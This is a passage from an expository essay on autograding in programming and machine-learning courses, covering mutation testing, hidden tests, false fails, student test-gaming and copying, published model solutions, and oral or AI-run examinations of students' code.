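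Four mutants of the attention function can be made by deleting the transpose, the scaling or the mask, or by changing the softmax axis. A shape check with unequal dimensions catches only the missing transpose, for a mutation score of 25%. Comparing outputs with a reference implementation on random inputs catches all four. For softmax, if a mutant that doesn't subtract the maximum passes the tests, the test author can see that they forgot to include a large input value.

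Some mutants are correct programs. If a mutant fills the masked scores with −1,000,000,000 instead of minus infinity, the exponential still rounds to exactly zero, and the output is the same for any reasonable scores. No test can catch such an equivalent mutant, so somebody has to recognise it and remove it from the count.

Questioner, the autograder Challen and Nordick present in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2025), supports a large introductory course at the University of Illinois. The instructor writes a description and a solution, and Questioner compares each submission with that solution on randomly generated inputs. It sets the number of inputs using mutants, which are copies of the solution with deliberate bugs. For an exercise on checking whether three numbers are in strictly increasing order, Questioner made nine mutants and needed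 21 inputs to expose them all.

One of those mutants accepts a second number equal to the first, so it gives a wrong answer only if the first two numbers are equal and the third is larger. If the inputs were random whole numbers from 0 to 9, this would happen 4.5% of the time, and by the escape formula the mutant would survive 21 inputs about 38% of the time. If the inputs were spread evenly over all 32-bit integers, they would practically never catch it. The chance of catching a mutant therefore depends on how the tool picks its inputs. When a mutant survives, Questioner shows it to the instructor, who can supply special values or declare the mutant equivalent.

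By 2025 one instructor had written 771 exercises this way for the course. Challen and Nordick report that they never had to drop a quiz question because the autograder was inaccurate. They also point out that students complain loudly when it rejects code they believe is right but tend to keep quiet when it accepts wrong code. The lack of dropped questions is therefore good evidence against widespread false fails but weak evidence about false passes.

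Mutants also only approximate student mistakes. Each one changes the model solution in a single place, but a student who has misunderstood attention may write a program that no small edit of the solution would produce. Questioner lets instructors add wrong programs by hand, and a course that keeps old submissions could take them from there. In the 2022 study by Clegg and colleagues, the best single predictor of consistent marks was how well a suite caught other students' faulty programs, slightly ahead of its mutation score. All the measured properties together explained only about a quarter of the variation.

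### What hidden tests add

Students cannot read nbgrader's hidden tests beforehand or change them, because nbgrader removes the tests from the student's copy and restores them at marking time. Instructors can also keep hidden tests on a server. In one University of Illinois assignment on the transformer, students get visible tests to run on their own computers, and a marking service then tests their submitted code on hidden data.

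Hidden tests catch programs that work only on the visible examples, whether the student deliberately fitted the code to those examples or stopped working on it once the visible tests passed. For example, a hidden test on a Japanese greeting would catch the faulty text decoder described earlier, which works on "hello". But hiding a test doesn't make it more sensitive. A hidden shape check misses the same faults as a visible one, and hidden random inputs miss a rare fault as often as visible ones do.

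Hidden tests also cannot detect copying, because their results depend only on what the code does. Correct code passes whether the student wrote it, copied it, or got it from a partner or a language model. Hidden tests therefore strengthen only the evidence that the code is correct.

Random tests also make feedback worse. To run one without a server, CS 61A staff combined the correct results of 100 games into a hash, a short code from which students could not recover the results. Students' computers compared it with the hash of their own program's results, so students learned only whether they had passed. The median time to fix an error was 3.4 hours for the random test and 18 minutes for the hand-written tests. Sridhara and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the hidden results and partly to the wider range of errors that the random test caught. In a survey with 1,245 responses, 19% of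 students reported spending more than four hours on such errors.

Hashes work better for checking a dice game, whose scores are whole numbers, than for checking neural networks. Two correct programs may return 0.123449 and 0.123451, which have completely different hashes. Rounding to four decimal places before hashing usually helps, but these numbers round to 0.1234 and 0.1235, so one of the two correct programs still fails.

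### Right programs that fail

When a correct program fails, the reason is often unrelated to the idea the exercise is about. Unit tests usually require particular function and class names, a limitation that the systematic review *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (2023) also points out. A working program can therefore fail because the student renamed a function. Notebooks reduce this problem by supplying the function stub.

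A test can also check for behavior that the exercise never specified. When Wrenn and colleagues checked the student tests against only one correct solution instead of several, the expanded suites rejected 98% of the DocDiff programs and 89% of the MapReduce programs, many of them correct. The extra tests required programs to match that one solution even where the exercise allowed other behavior. For example, if an exercise asks students to sort numbers into a tree without saying which side duplicates go on, a test that requires them on the left will reject a correct program that puts them on the right.

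GPT-4 made a similar mistake in Auckland. Its tests passed only 0.2% of the wrong programs, far fewer than the instructors' tests did, but they rejected about 7% of the right ones. Nearly all of these false fails came from two exercises where its tests used inputs that the problem ruled out. On one of them, the tests wrongly rejected 861 of 976 programs. The model dates from early 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but a single bad test can fail most of a class, whether a person or a model wrote it.

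Many machine-learning exercises have more than one right answer. For example, principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, and a direction is still correct if all its signs are reversed. A test that accepts only one of the two would reject a correct answer. The exercise writer can instead test the property that defines a correct answer, or specify the sign in the instructions. *Beyond Simple Input-Output Assessment Tasks* (2026) describes a machine-learning course that takes the second approach, rewriting exercises so that each has exactly one correct output. Some students in the course complained that the messages for failed tests gave too little information.

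Numerical differences between library versions can also make correct programs fail. The Illinois transformer assignment compares students' output with stored results, and the instructors warn that students may see small discrepancies unless they install PyTorch 2.0.1. The marking service avoids this problem by generating the expected results itself. Any course can do the same by running the reference solution on the student's machine, but the student may then be able to read the solution.

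One of the assignment's visible tests is very strict. It checks a table of positional encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position in a transformer, by adding up the errors over the whole table and requiring the total to be less than 0.00005. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the test fails if roughly 840 entries of that size differ from the stored ones by the smallest possible amount. In a table for 50 positions with 512 numbers each, that is about 3% of the entries. A student who computed the same formula in a different order could easily exceed the limit. A wider tolerance would allow most such differences.

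False fails can be especially harmful to someone working alone, who may spend an evening changing correct code until it matches the reference solution. But they tend to get noticed, because students report them.

### Machine-learning assignments

There appears to be no published audit that runs a machine-learning course's unit tests on student programs known to be right or wrong. Gwardys's experiments with planted bugs come close, but they tested a general debugging tool on professional models. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) compares a language model's marks for 171 archived lab submissions with those given by teaching staff. This comparison measures how well the two graders agree, not how often unit tests are wrong.

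Even a quick look at individual notebooks can reveal faulty tests. The University of Illinois' *MP06* asks students to write a linear layer and an attention function, including the code that computes their gradients, and compares the results with PyTorch's using `allclose`. For the linear layer, it sets the absolute tolerance to `1e3` (1,000), presumably a slip for `1e-3` (0.001). For attention, the tolerance is 100. The linear layer's correct outputs in this check are rarely larger than 3, so a function that returned zeros of the right shape for every output and gradient would pass.

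The notebook also prints the largest difference from PyTorch's answer, so an attentive student could notice a problem. The instructors tell students that the graded tests use a very similar setup, but the notebook doesn't give the tolerance of those tests. The two checks that nbgrader recommends before release would not reveal the mistake, because the model solution passes and the empty stub raises an error before the comparison runs. Running the test on a deliberately wrong solution that returns zeros would reveal it.

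## Submission records: guessing, gaming and copied solutions

Two students can submit the same correct softmax function, one after working through the formula and the other after changing lines until the test passed. Any test of the finished code will give both the same result. But some courses record every submission with its time and score, and a few keep every saved version of the code. Researchers have used these records to work out how students arrived at passing code. Nearly all the records come from programming and physics courses that gave marks or certificates, where students had more reason to take shortcuts than they would in an ungraded notebook.

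### Letting the autograder do the checking

Students in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia work in pairs on a large project. An autograder marks the first part, about 1,000 lines of code, with 42 unit tests. In autumn 2019 pairs could ask for a mark every 12 hours and their best one counted, so a failed attempt did not lower their mark. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021) found in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity* that 8.5% of submissions scored lower than the one before, and that 46% of pairs had at least one such drop. Students were also supposed to write their own tests, but these often lagged behind their marks, and many pairs apparently wrote them only after the code had passed the autograder's tests.

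The next term, the instructors introduced a penalty for drops in score. They forgave each pair's largest drop and deducted half of every other drop from the pair's final mark. A drop from 89% to 87%, if not forgiven, would limit the final mark to 99%.

| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Winter 2020, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 163 | 137 |
| Submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2.0% |
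| Pairs with at least one drop | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Average mark | 92% | 82% |

The typical pair got almost the same mark with half as many submissions, so many of the earlier submissions were probably unnecessary. The fall in the average mark is harder to interpret. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that free resubmission had inflated the old marks, though they call this conjecture. Some of the fall came from caution, as twelve groups said they had stopped at 90–95% to avoid risking a penalty, and another waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline. Even if each of the twelve lost 10 points and the other lost all 100, the average for 137 pairs would drop by only 1.6 points. The penalties themselves averaged about 1.5 points.

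That leaves most of the ten-point fall unexplained. Some pairs may previously have reached high marks by trial and error, as the researchers suspect. But the penalty also meant that pairs could lose marks by seeking feedback, so weaker pairs may have left faults in their code that another unpenalized attempt would have revealed.

At the same time, the instructors also dropped the 12-hour wait and the marks for students' own tests, and supplied some basic tests that pairs could run freely. The first term's submission count included uploads that students made only to share code with their partner, so part of the fall from 9.0 to 4.6 may reflect fewer of these uploads. In the survey, which is more direct evidence of overreliance, 83 of 241 students said that the penalty made them test their own code more, and 50 mentioned stress.

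Another attempt in a notebook takes a few seconds, and better feedback also makes it easier to pass by guessing. Suppose a student writing the attention function is unsure about four things: which axis to run softmax along, whether to mask above or below the diagonal, whether to mask the diagonal itself, and whether to apply the mask before or after the softmax. With two options for each, there are 16 combinations, one of which is correct. If the test reports only pass or fail, a student who tries them in random order will need 8.5 attempts on average. If the test identifies which of the four choices are wrong, the student will pass by the second attempt.

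An instructor who saw a dozen failures in two minutes followed by a pass would have good reason to suspect guessing. But a notebook on a student's own computer doesn't normally send anyone a record of the attempts.

### Does the feedback help?

Relying on test feedback can be fine if it helps students improve. In *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), Zhang, Burte and colleagues followed 199 students through five projects in an introductory Python course at five American community colleges. The autograder put the feedback for each submission on a separate web page, so the researchers could see whether the student had opened it. Students submitted 66 times on average and never opened 28% of the feedback pages.

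The researchers then looked at cases where a student scored below full marks and tried the same task again. Most of these new attempts did not score higher, even when the student had opened the feedback. The share that did was 38.5% when students had opened the feedback and 33.8% when they hadn't. The difference is hard to attribute to chance, but it is small, at about five extra improvements per hundred attempts.

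Students chose whether to check the feedback, and those who did may have been more careful students. Time spent may also explain part of the result, because the hours a student put into a project correlated slightly more strongly with the score (0.34) than the number of feedback checks did (0.27). Zhang and colleagues also measured improvement with the same tests that produced the feedback, so a student who patched the code to make an error message go away would count as improving in the same way as one who understood the error.

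A numerical methods course for third-year mechanical engineers at Texas A&M University tried to keep the benefits of autograder feedback while making students less reliant on it. Students write functions, such as one that finds where an equation equals zero, and these exercises are closer to a machine-learning notebook than the Vancouver project is. According to *Coding Competency and Confidence to Prepare for Opportunity* (Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay, 2025), the instructors hid some tests until after the final submission, hid more as the course went on, and had removed the autograder altogether by the end.

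The evidence on whether this worked is very thin. Of 177 students, six answered a survey about the project and ten answered one about the individual assignments. Four of the six agreed that hidden tests had helped them learn to test and debug on their own. In the other survey, nine of the ten said the autograder had improved their coding, but two said it had made them too reliant on instant feedback. Students could resubmit as often as they liked, and Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay acknowledge that they don't know which students thought about the feedback and which used trial and error until they got full marks.

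Instructors could easily copy this design in a notebook by supplying full tests for the first few exercises and none for the last. To find out whether it helps, they would have to compare students who got these tests with students who got full tests for every exercise.

### Tricking the tests

A student who guesses for long enough at least ends up with a program that solves the problem, but one who games the test may not. In *Smart Like a Fox*, Kratzke (2019) looked for gaming in 3,344 submissions from 192 students in two first-semester Java courses in Lübeck. The search began when a student's draft turned out to contain a line that inspected the marking system and did nothing to solve the exercise.

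Each week, a script picked out suspicious submissions, such as those with a great many test runs, a sudden jump to full marks or an unusual number of `if` statements. Kratzke added ten random ones and read through the whole sample by hand. The students didn't know that anyone was looking, or that the system kept their earlier drafts. The search found 105 cases, which fell into four patterns:

- Overfitting (66 cases): the program recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.
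- Evasion (31 cases): the program gives correct answers but avoids the technique that the exercise is supposed to practise. For example, a function that should work by calling itself may contain an ordinary loop instead.
- Redirection (6 cases): the program calls the instructor's reference solution and returns whatever it gets back.
- Injection (2 cases): the program interferes with the marking step, so that it awards points without regard to the answers.

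One of the exercises asked for a function that counts how often a character occurs in a piece of text, ignoring capitals. Translated into Python and shortened, an overfitted answer looks like this:

```python
def count_char(c, s):
    if c == "a" and s == "Abc": return 1
    if c == "x" and s == "ABC": return 0
    if c == "!" and s == "!!!": return 3
    return 42
```

It passes the three examples but is wrong on almost everything else. Kratzke calls this a last resort for novices who can't solve the problem, and found that counting words such as `if` and `return` detected it very effectively.

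The 105 cases don't show how common gaming is. Kratzke mentions a figure of about 15% of students but warns against drawing quantitative conclusions, because the script chose submissions that already looked suspicious. Kratzke also sometimes added checks after discovering a trick, which would have stopped students from repeating it.

The proportions would probably be different in machine-learning notebooks. Stored answers are useless against a test that draws new inputs from `torch.randn` each time, so the commonest trick in Lübeck would rarely work. Evasion, on the other hand, is very easy. A student can complete the softmax exercise with one line:

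```python
    return torch.softmax(x, dim=dim)
```

This passes every test in the softmax example, and would still pass if the instructor added tests with very large scores. It is also a kind of redirection, since the test uses the same PyTorch function as its reference. In most other settings it would be the best answer, because a professional has no reason to rewrite a function that the library already supplies. It counts as gaming only because the exercise asked the student to build softmax from simpler operations, and comparing outputs can't show whether the student did so.

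Kratzke considered some simple defences and found them wanting. Hiding the test inputs would stop students from storing the answers, but it would also leave them not knowing why they had lost points. Limiting the number of `return` statements didn't work because students could combine several conditions into one. Kratzke instead recommends three measures:

- random test inputs, against overfitting;
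- automatic inspection of the code for forbidden constructs, against evasion and redirection;
- running the student's code separately from the marking code, against redirection and injection.

Kratzke developed JEdUnit, a testing framework for Java courses, from these recommendations. In a later trial in another course, it detected the four patterns and cheating fell to zero, though such a trial can count only the tricks that the framework recognises.

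For the softmax exercise, the second measure would be to check that the student's function doesn't call the library's softmax. The check should examine the structure of the code instead of searching its text, or it will reject a correct program with `torch.softmax` in a comment.

### Copied answers in online courses

None of these measures detects copied code. To do that, researchers have to look at when and how the answer arrived.

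Large online courses have made this possible for one kind of copying. Many courses on the edX platform have a button that shows the correct answer once a student has submitted one. A student can open a second account, use it to collect the answers and then enter them in the main account. Northcutt, Ho and Chuang (2015), in *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses*, searched for this in the logs of 115 courses from Harvard and MIT. For every question that two accounts had in common, they calculated

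Δt = (time the main account submitted the right answer) − (time the other account saw it)

If two friends who study together own the accounts, Δt will be positive for some questions and negative for others, but if one account exists to supply the other with answers, Δt will nearly always be positive and often only a few seconds. The researchers required a 90% probability that more than 90% of a pair's time differences were positive. Twelve positive differences out of twelve did not meet this condition. They also required that 90% of the differences be under five minutes, that the accounts had shared an internet address, and that only the main account had earned a certificate.

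By these criteria, students earned 1,237 of 155,301 certificates (about 0.8%) with the help of a second account. Among people with at least 20 certificates, 25% had done this at least once. Computer science courses had the lowest rate of any subject area, 0.1%.

These criteria are strict, and looser ones detect many more cases. In *Copying@Scale*, Alexandron, Ruipérez-Valiente and colleagues (2017) studied a single physics course. They allowed up to 24 hours between seeing an answer and submitting it, and included answers that the second account had found by repeated guessing. They detected copying by 65 of the 502 people who earned a certificate (12.9%), while Northcutt's method had detected it by 12 in the same course. They also examined the logs of ten of the 65 by hand and judged all ten cases genuine, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth for that course.

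They also checked whether students had tried the question first. They counted a student as having tried if, before the second account opened the question, the main account had submitted a wrong answer or kept the question open for at least 30 seconds. By this generous standard, certificate earners had made no attempt in 78% of cases. About 3.7% of certificate earners got more than half of their correct answers by copying.

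Students seem to have copied mainly to earn the certificate. About 85% of those who earned one had enough points by the seventh of the course's ten sections, and copying dropped sharply from then on. Students also attempted fewer questions after that point, which explains part of the drop.

Courses can make this kind of copying harder by withholding answers until the deadline or by giving each account different numbers. Northcutt and colleagues found a rate of 0.1% in science and technology courses that did so for at least half of their questions, compared with 1.2% in courses that did neither. In the physics course, students had copied 4.1% of their correct answers to questions with random numbers and 6.1% of the rest. They copied 6.4% of the answers to one quiz where staff had left the answer button on by mistake, compared with an average of 3.8% for the other quizzes. But withholding answers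 deprives honest students of quick feedback.

The 0.1% figure for computer science shouldn't reassure programming teachers, because Northcutt's method relies on clicks on the answer button and can't detect a program copied from a classmate or a public code repository. Good figures for copying from repositories are hard to find. Yan, McKeown, Sahami and Piech presented a detection tool called TMOSS at a computing education conference. According to an attendee's *SIGCSE 2018 notes* (2018), they distinguished between students who submit an online solution unchanged, those who look at one and modify it, and those who look at one and then work independently. TMOSS uses snapshots of the code saved each time the student compiled it. An early snapshot may closely resemble the online solution even if the student has disguised the final version.

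Copying also seems to go with weaker exam results. As MIT News reported, a team led by David Palazzo detected copied homework in the submission records of an online physics system. Students who copied problems with algebraic answers did worse on similar problems in the final exam, by the equivalent of two letter grades, but no worse on conceptual questions. Weaker students may copy more, which would explain some of the gap, but if it explained all of it, we would expect the copiers to do worse on the conceptual questions too. The pattern is consistent with copiers missing out on algebra practice. If the same is true of notebooks, a student who copies the attention function may be able to explain what attention is for but struggle to write the function.

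### Why alignment courses publish their solutions

Online course providers can hide the answers for a while, but alignment courses that publish their exercises for anyone to use generally don't try to. ARENA says it put its materials online, for individuals and study groups to use at their own pace, because it received far more applications than it had places and the field needs ways to train people on a larger scale. For someone working alone, a published solution can partly replace a teaching assistant. It also lets people carry on when a later exercise needs a function they couldn't write. ARENA doesn't mark the exercises, so hiding the answers wouldn't protect any marks.

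Another reason is the worked-example effect, the finding that novices can learn more from studying solved problems than from attempting problems unaided. The usual explanation is that beginners searching for any way forward have little attention left for the general method. *Experimenting with Model Solutions as a Support Mechanism* (Nygren, Leinonen and colleagues, 2019) reviews some of this research. Studying an example can improve students' performance on a related problem afterwards. But students who know little about the subject may copy an example word for word. Detailed guidance that helps novices can also hold back more advanced students, an effect psychologists call expertise reversal.

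This research supports publishing solutions only up to a point, because its worked examples usually solve a different problem from the one the student has to do next. A notebook's solution solves the exercise itself, so a student who has read it may have nothing left to practise on. A course could fix this by adding a variation. For instance, after reading the solution for causal attention, the student could write a version in which each token attends only to itself and the three tokens before it. This version needs a different mask, so a student who copied the published one would fail the test.

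ARENA participants also vary a lot in experience. A notebook solution that helps a newcomer to PyTorch may deprive an experienced programmer of useful practice.

### Model solutions in Helsinki

An introductory Java course at the University of Helsinki let students see model solutions before they had solved the exercises. Students earned one coin for every 16 exercises they completed, and could spend a coin to see one solution. They could submit the model solution as their own and get full credit. In an earlier version of the course, students could view as many solutions as they liked.

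Among the 147 students Nygren and colleagues analysed, those who spent a larger share of their coins tended to do worse on the programming part of the final exam. The correlation was −0.46, so spending accounted for about 21% of the variation in results. With unrestricted access, the correlation had been −0.71, or about 50% of the variation.

The correlation does not show that reading solutions caused the poor results, because students were not assigned at random to see them, and those who were already struggling had more need of them. The limit on coins may have led some of the weakest students to drop out before the exam, which would weaken the correlation. The ceiling effect that the researchers noticed in the exam would also weaken it, since the median score was 93% and scores were bunched too close to the maximum to tell students apart.

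Usage patterns suggest that students often turned to solutions when they were stuck or short of time. They viewed more solutions for exercises they rated as difficult (a correlation of 0.77) and more as a deadline approached. On the first week's deadline day, students viewed solutions for about 2% of the exercises they completed, compared with about 30% on the last week's deadline day. When access to solutions was unrestricted, students also stopped coming to the walk-in labs, where staff could help them in person, but they returned after the coins were introduced.

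Half of the 885 students in an introductory course used the "See Solution" button in the course's AI assistant, according to *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (2025).

Nygren and colleagues found no significant correlation between exam results and the time students took to submit after viewing a solution. They had hoped to use this time to separate students who studied the solution from those who merely copied it. But students who took a long time might have been studying carefully or taking a break, and some who submitted quickly might have needed only one missing line.

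### Reading, rebuilding and pasting

What a student learns from a published solution probably depends a great deal on how they use it, such as whether they try the exercise before reading it. Suppose a student's softmax works on small scores but returns NaN on large ones. When they read the solution, they can see which line prevents this, and they already know what happens without it. A student who reads the solution first may take that line for a minor detail.

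Some evidence favours trying first, although it comes from homework questions in lecture courses, not from programming. Glass, whose study with Mengxue Kang covered 2,433 students, told Rutgers that students should work out an answer and commit to it before looking up the correct one, because they are then likely to remember it. Sean Kang, an expert on learning who wasn't involved in the study, cautions in Science News for Students' *You should guess answers to your homework before searching online* that the students weren't randomly assigned to either method, so those who worked out their own answers may have differed in other ways.

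A student can also read the solution, close it and rebuild the function from an empty stub. This is harder than reading because the student has to recall each step in order. But softmax is only three lines long, and most people could repeat them from memory a minute later without understanding them. Rebuilding is a better check of understanding after a day's delay, or if the student has to change something, such as the arrangement of the input array.

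Typing out code while looking at it demands even less of students, but may still be useful. Leinonen, Hellas and Edwards (2023) studied this practice, which they call code mimicking, in *Seeing Program Output Improves Novice Learning Gains*. More experienced students benefited whether or not they could see what the program printed, but seeing the output improved novices' learning. The researchers recommend that systems for beginners encourage or even require them to run their code before submitting it, which is easy to do in a notebook.

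When a student pastes in the published solution, passing the test isn't evidence about the student, because the course staff already knew that the solution would pass. Copying can still be sensible for routine matters such as logging.

All of these methods produce the same pass message. A record of which students opened the solution before passing could make that message more informative. In the first hypothetical class described earlier, 570 of the 770 students who passed understood the exercise, or 74%. If 57 of those 570 had opened the solution before passing, along with 150 of the 200 who passed without understanding, then 91% of the students who passed without opening it would have understood the exercise (513 of 563), compared with 28% of those who had opened it (57 of 207).

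These numbers are invented, and a real record would separate the groups less cleanly. A student can read the solution in another browser tab, on a public website or on a partner's screen. If the record affected marks, students would also have a reason to look at the solution somewhere the record doesn't cover.

Someone who studies an ungraded notebook alone doesn't have this incentive. Physics students copied less once they had earned their certificates, which suggests that much of the copying would disappear if there were nothing to earn. But people can also overestimate their understanding without meaning to deceive anyone. Each line of a good solution makes sense when read, so it is easy to mistake following the code for being able to write it. A student who passes after eleven failed guesses can make the same mistake by remembering the pass better than the failures. Students in a taught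 course may discover the mistake in an exam. Those working alone can test themselves by deleting their answer and redoing the exercise a few days later without looking at the solution.

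## Questioning students about code that passed

A teacher can check whether a student understands a program that passed by asking the student about it. Questions about the learner's code concern the structure or behaviour of the student's own program, such as what its inner loop does or what it would return for a different input. Since the code already works, a poor answer suggests that the student does not fully understand it. Most of the evidence again comes from general programming courses.

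### Explaining a working program

In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) asked such questions in an online introductory JavaScript course in Finland. The course was taught in English to people who weren't studying for a degree at a Finnish university. Some had never programmed, and others had worked in software for years.

For one exercise, students wrote a function that joins the name of a musical note to its pitch, so that "G" and 4 give "G4". After submitting it, they answered three questions in a one-line text box: what the function's two parameters are called, where the parameter values come from when they test the function on the web page they were given, and how returning a value differs from printing it. For another exercise, students used nested loops to print a countdown for each of three rockets, then described what each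 loop does.

One researcher sorted the answers into categories, and a second re-sorted 18% of them and agreed with the first on 86% of those. The standard for a correct answer was lenient. An answer saying that the outer loop goes through the rockets counted as correct even if it didn't mention that the loop also starts each countdown. About half of the answers to that question were incomplete in this way.

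Even so, 27 of the 72 students (38%) whose note function passed every test got at least one question wrong, as did 20 of the 66 (30%) whose countdown passed. Nearly everyone could name the parameters, but a third of those who answered couldn't say where the values came from, and 28% couldn't explain the difference between returning and printing. In the rocket exercise, several students wrote that the inner loop prints "Lift off!", although that line comes after the countdown. A third exercise, about a piano on a web page, had harder questions, and about half of the students got at least one wrong. Lehtinen and colleagues treat that part as exploratory because only 33 students answered the questions.

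These shares are not far from the 26% of passing students who didn't understand the exercise in the first hypothetical class described earlier. They may be a little too high, because some students probably didn't try very hard. The questions were worth less than 0.4% of the points needed to pass the course, and every answer earned the same credit.

The researchers also checked how students did afterwards. The table gives medians for students whose programs passed all the tests.

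| Exercise and later measure | Got a question wrong | Got every question right |
|---|---|---|
| Note function: points earned in the next four chapters | 50% | 98% |
| Note function: exercises attempted in the last four rounds | 33% | 75% |
| Rocket countdown: points earned in the next four chapters | 71% | 86% |
| Rocket countdown: exercises attempted in the last four rounds | 64% | 74% |

For the note function, the differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. An instructor who had only the test results would have put all 72 students in the same group. For the countdown, the differences are in the same direction but could easily be due to chance. Lehtinen and colleagues conclude that correct answers, at least to questions well matched to the teaching, are more strongly associated with later success and retention than submitting a correct program is. The comparison with failing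 programs is based on very few students, since only 11 of the 82 who answered about the note function had a failing program.

Students who had taken programming courses before also tended to answer better (a correlation of 0.43), so the questions may partly have identified students with experience, who would have done well later anyway. This hardly matters for predicting who needs help, but it means the study can't show that understanding the note function helped students in later chapters.

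### An examination on operating-systems code

In spring 2026, students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel wrote much larger programs and could use AI assistants to write them. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes how an AI system then examined all 247 students on what they had submitted.

Each student sat at a locked-down computer in a recorded room, with the submitted code on one side of the screen and the questions on the other. A language model generated three questions about specific lines, and the student typed the answers. The student had 16 minutes, not counting the time the model took to generate the next question. Each answer was scored from 1 to 5. A student got a 3 for explaining what the code does but not why, and a 5 for also explaining why in terms of how the operating system works. A score of at least 4 led to a harder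 question, and a score of 2.5 or less led to an easier one.

One student had written an empty signal handler, a function that runs when the operating system interrupts a program, and did all the printing elsewhere. When asked why they didn't print inside the handler, the student replied that this would make it harder to keep track of the signals and would be "not maintainable ugly". The answer earned a 3 because it gave practical reasons but missed the main one, that the usual printing function isn't safe to call from a signal handler. Testing the program's output would not have shown whether the student knew this.

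A second model graded the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third graded code quality without access to the transcript. The course also ran automated tests on the first two exercises. The table covers students who took the oral examination on each exercise.

| Exercise | Students | Automated tests | Oral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: scripts in bash | 83 | Median 100; 98.8% scored at least 90 | Median 80, range 47 to 100 |
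| 2: processes and threads in C | 162 | Median 100; 99.4% scored at least 90 | Median 81, range 15 to 93 |
| 3: signals and scheduling in C | 216 | None | Median 88, range 48 to 97 |

On exercise 2, then, practically everyone's program worked, but some students could explain theirs well and a few could hardly explain theirs at all.

To check whether the wide spread of oral scores was just noise, Sarne and colleagues compared the scores with students' average grades in the rest of their degree. On exercise 3 the correlation was 0.419, so grades accounted for about 18% of the variation in students' rank on the oral examination. The correlations on the other two exercises were 0.330 and 0.392. Code quality had practically no correlation with either the oral score (−0.073 on exercise 3) or grades.

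The reviewing model wrongly deducted code quality points from 148 of the 216 students for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. With those points restored, the correlation between oral score and code quality is 0.002, which does not change the conclusion.

The results suggest that when students can get help from AI, their explanations of their code are better evidence of understanding than good code, which shows little. This evidence is limited because average grades also reflect other things, including exam technique and fluent writing. Students who typed longer answers got higher oral scores and also tended to have better grades. For exercise 3, holding answer length constant lowers the correlation between oral scores and average grades from 0.415 to 0.349, so length explains only part of it. For exercise 1, the remaining correlation could be due to chance.

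Two staff reports show that the look of the code can be misleading. One student's code had strong signs of machine generation, but the student explained a six-stage chain of commands step by step and scored 92. Another couldn't explain a `break` statement in a loop in their own script, claimed the loop would keep running, and scored 69. Because every student could use AI, the study can't show whether AI made anyone's understanding worse. That takes a randomised experiment, such as the one in the next section.

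### When nearly everyone scores 100

The test scores from Bar-Ilan show the same ceiling effect as the Helsinki exam, with a median of 100% compared with 93% in Helsinki. The effect also appeared in the previous year's Bar-Ilan course, where 62.5% of students averaged exactly 100 over four autograded exercises.

A ceiling limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. The correlation between two scores x and y is

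r = cov(x, y) / (sₓ · s_y)

where cov(x, y) measures how far the two scores rise and fall together, and sₓ and s_y are their standard deviations. If every student gets 100 on the tests, sₓ and the covariance are both zero, and the correlation is undefined. The tests contain no information about who is better than whom.

In practice a few students fall short of 100. Suppose that a share p of the class ties at the top and that the tests rank everyone else perfectly. The highest rank correlation that the tests can then have with an oral score without ties is

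√(1 − p³)

About 71% of the students examined on exercise 2 had exactly 100, which gives a maximum correlation of about 0.80, so the ties alone would shrink a correlation by only about a fifth. The bigger problem is that the tests awarded points only for output that matched exactly, so a student could lose points through a formatting slip. Nearly all of the other 29% scored in the 90s, and when most of the remaining variation comes from such slips, the scores can't correlate strongly with understanding or anything else.

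The correlations between test scores and oral scores were −0.084 on exercise 1 and 0.047 on exercise 2. Because of the ceiling on test scores, these figures don't show that automated tests are unrelated to understanding in general. Harder tests might have separated the students. Before the two exercises, staff told one group that automated tests would decide their grade and the other that the AI examination would. Sarne and colleagues expected the first group to score higher on the tests, but the median in both groups was 100, so the data couldn't reveal a difference.

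Notebooks that report only pass or fail have an even lower ceiling. Once everyone in a class has passed, the results are all the same, so they can't be correlated with any other measure.

### How far to trust the oral scores

No human examiner questioned the Bar-Ilan students, so nobody knows how often an experienced teacher would have agreed with the model. Human marks would also have been an imperfect standard. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded introductory programming work with the same marking scheme and showed almost no agreement.

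To measure the system's consistency, Sarne and colleagues had the model regrade the same 50 transcripts five times. The scores barely changed, with agreement of 0.978 on a measure where 1 means identical scores. But students' scores on two examinations, which covered different exercises and were typically three weeks apart, correlated at only 0.313. In another large course, scores from two five-minute oral examinations by staff correlated about as weakly, at 0.34.

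Averaging several examinations would help. If single examinations correlate r with one another, the reliability of an average of k of them is

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.313, two examinations give a reliability of 0.48, and reaching 0.80 takes nine. This estimate is pessimistic because a student may have understood one exercise better than the other, and the formula treats that difference as error. Still, 16 minutes of questions is weak evidence for judging one student, even if it is enough to describe a class.

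Retakes suggest the same thing. Students who disliked their result could ask for another examination, and in the 58 cases where they did, the median change was a gain of 11 points. Some had probably learned something in between, but second scores would tend to rise even without learning, because students mostly retook low scores and some low scores come from bad luck with the questions. The correlations above use first attempts, so retakes don't affect them.

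Students also filed 23 appeals, and staff upheld 16. Most were about the code review, including the error about the faulty file. Five challenged the oral score, and staff upheld all five. Those five are only about 1% of the graded cases, but students have little reason to report a mark that is too high, just as they have little reason to report a false pass.

The Bar-Ilan operating systems programs also differed from the code in a machine-learning notebook. They covered several files and involved many decisions, so the model could ask each student about choices that others hadn't made. Three correct lines of softmax look much the same whoever writes them, and the explanation is usually in the text just above the cell. This kind of questioning should work better for a whole transformer, or for a student's own project at the end of a course.

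### Questions in a machine-learning course, and in a beginners' one

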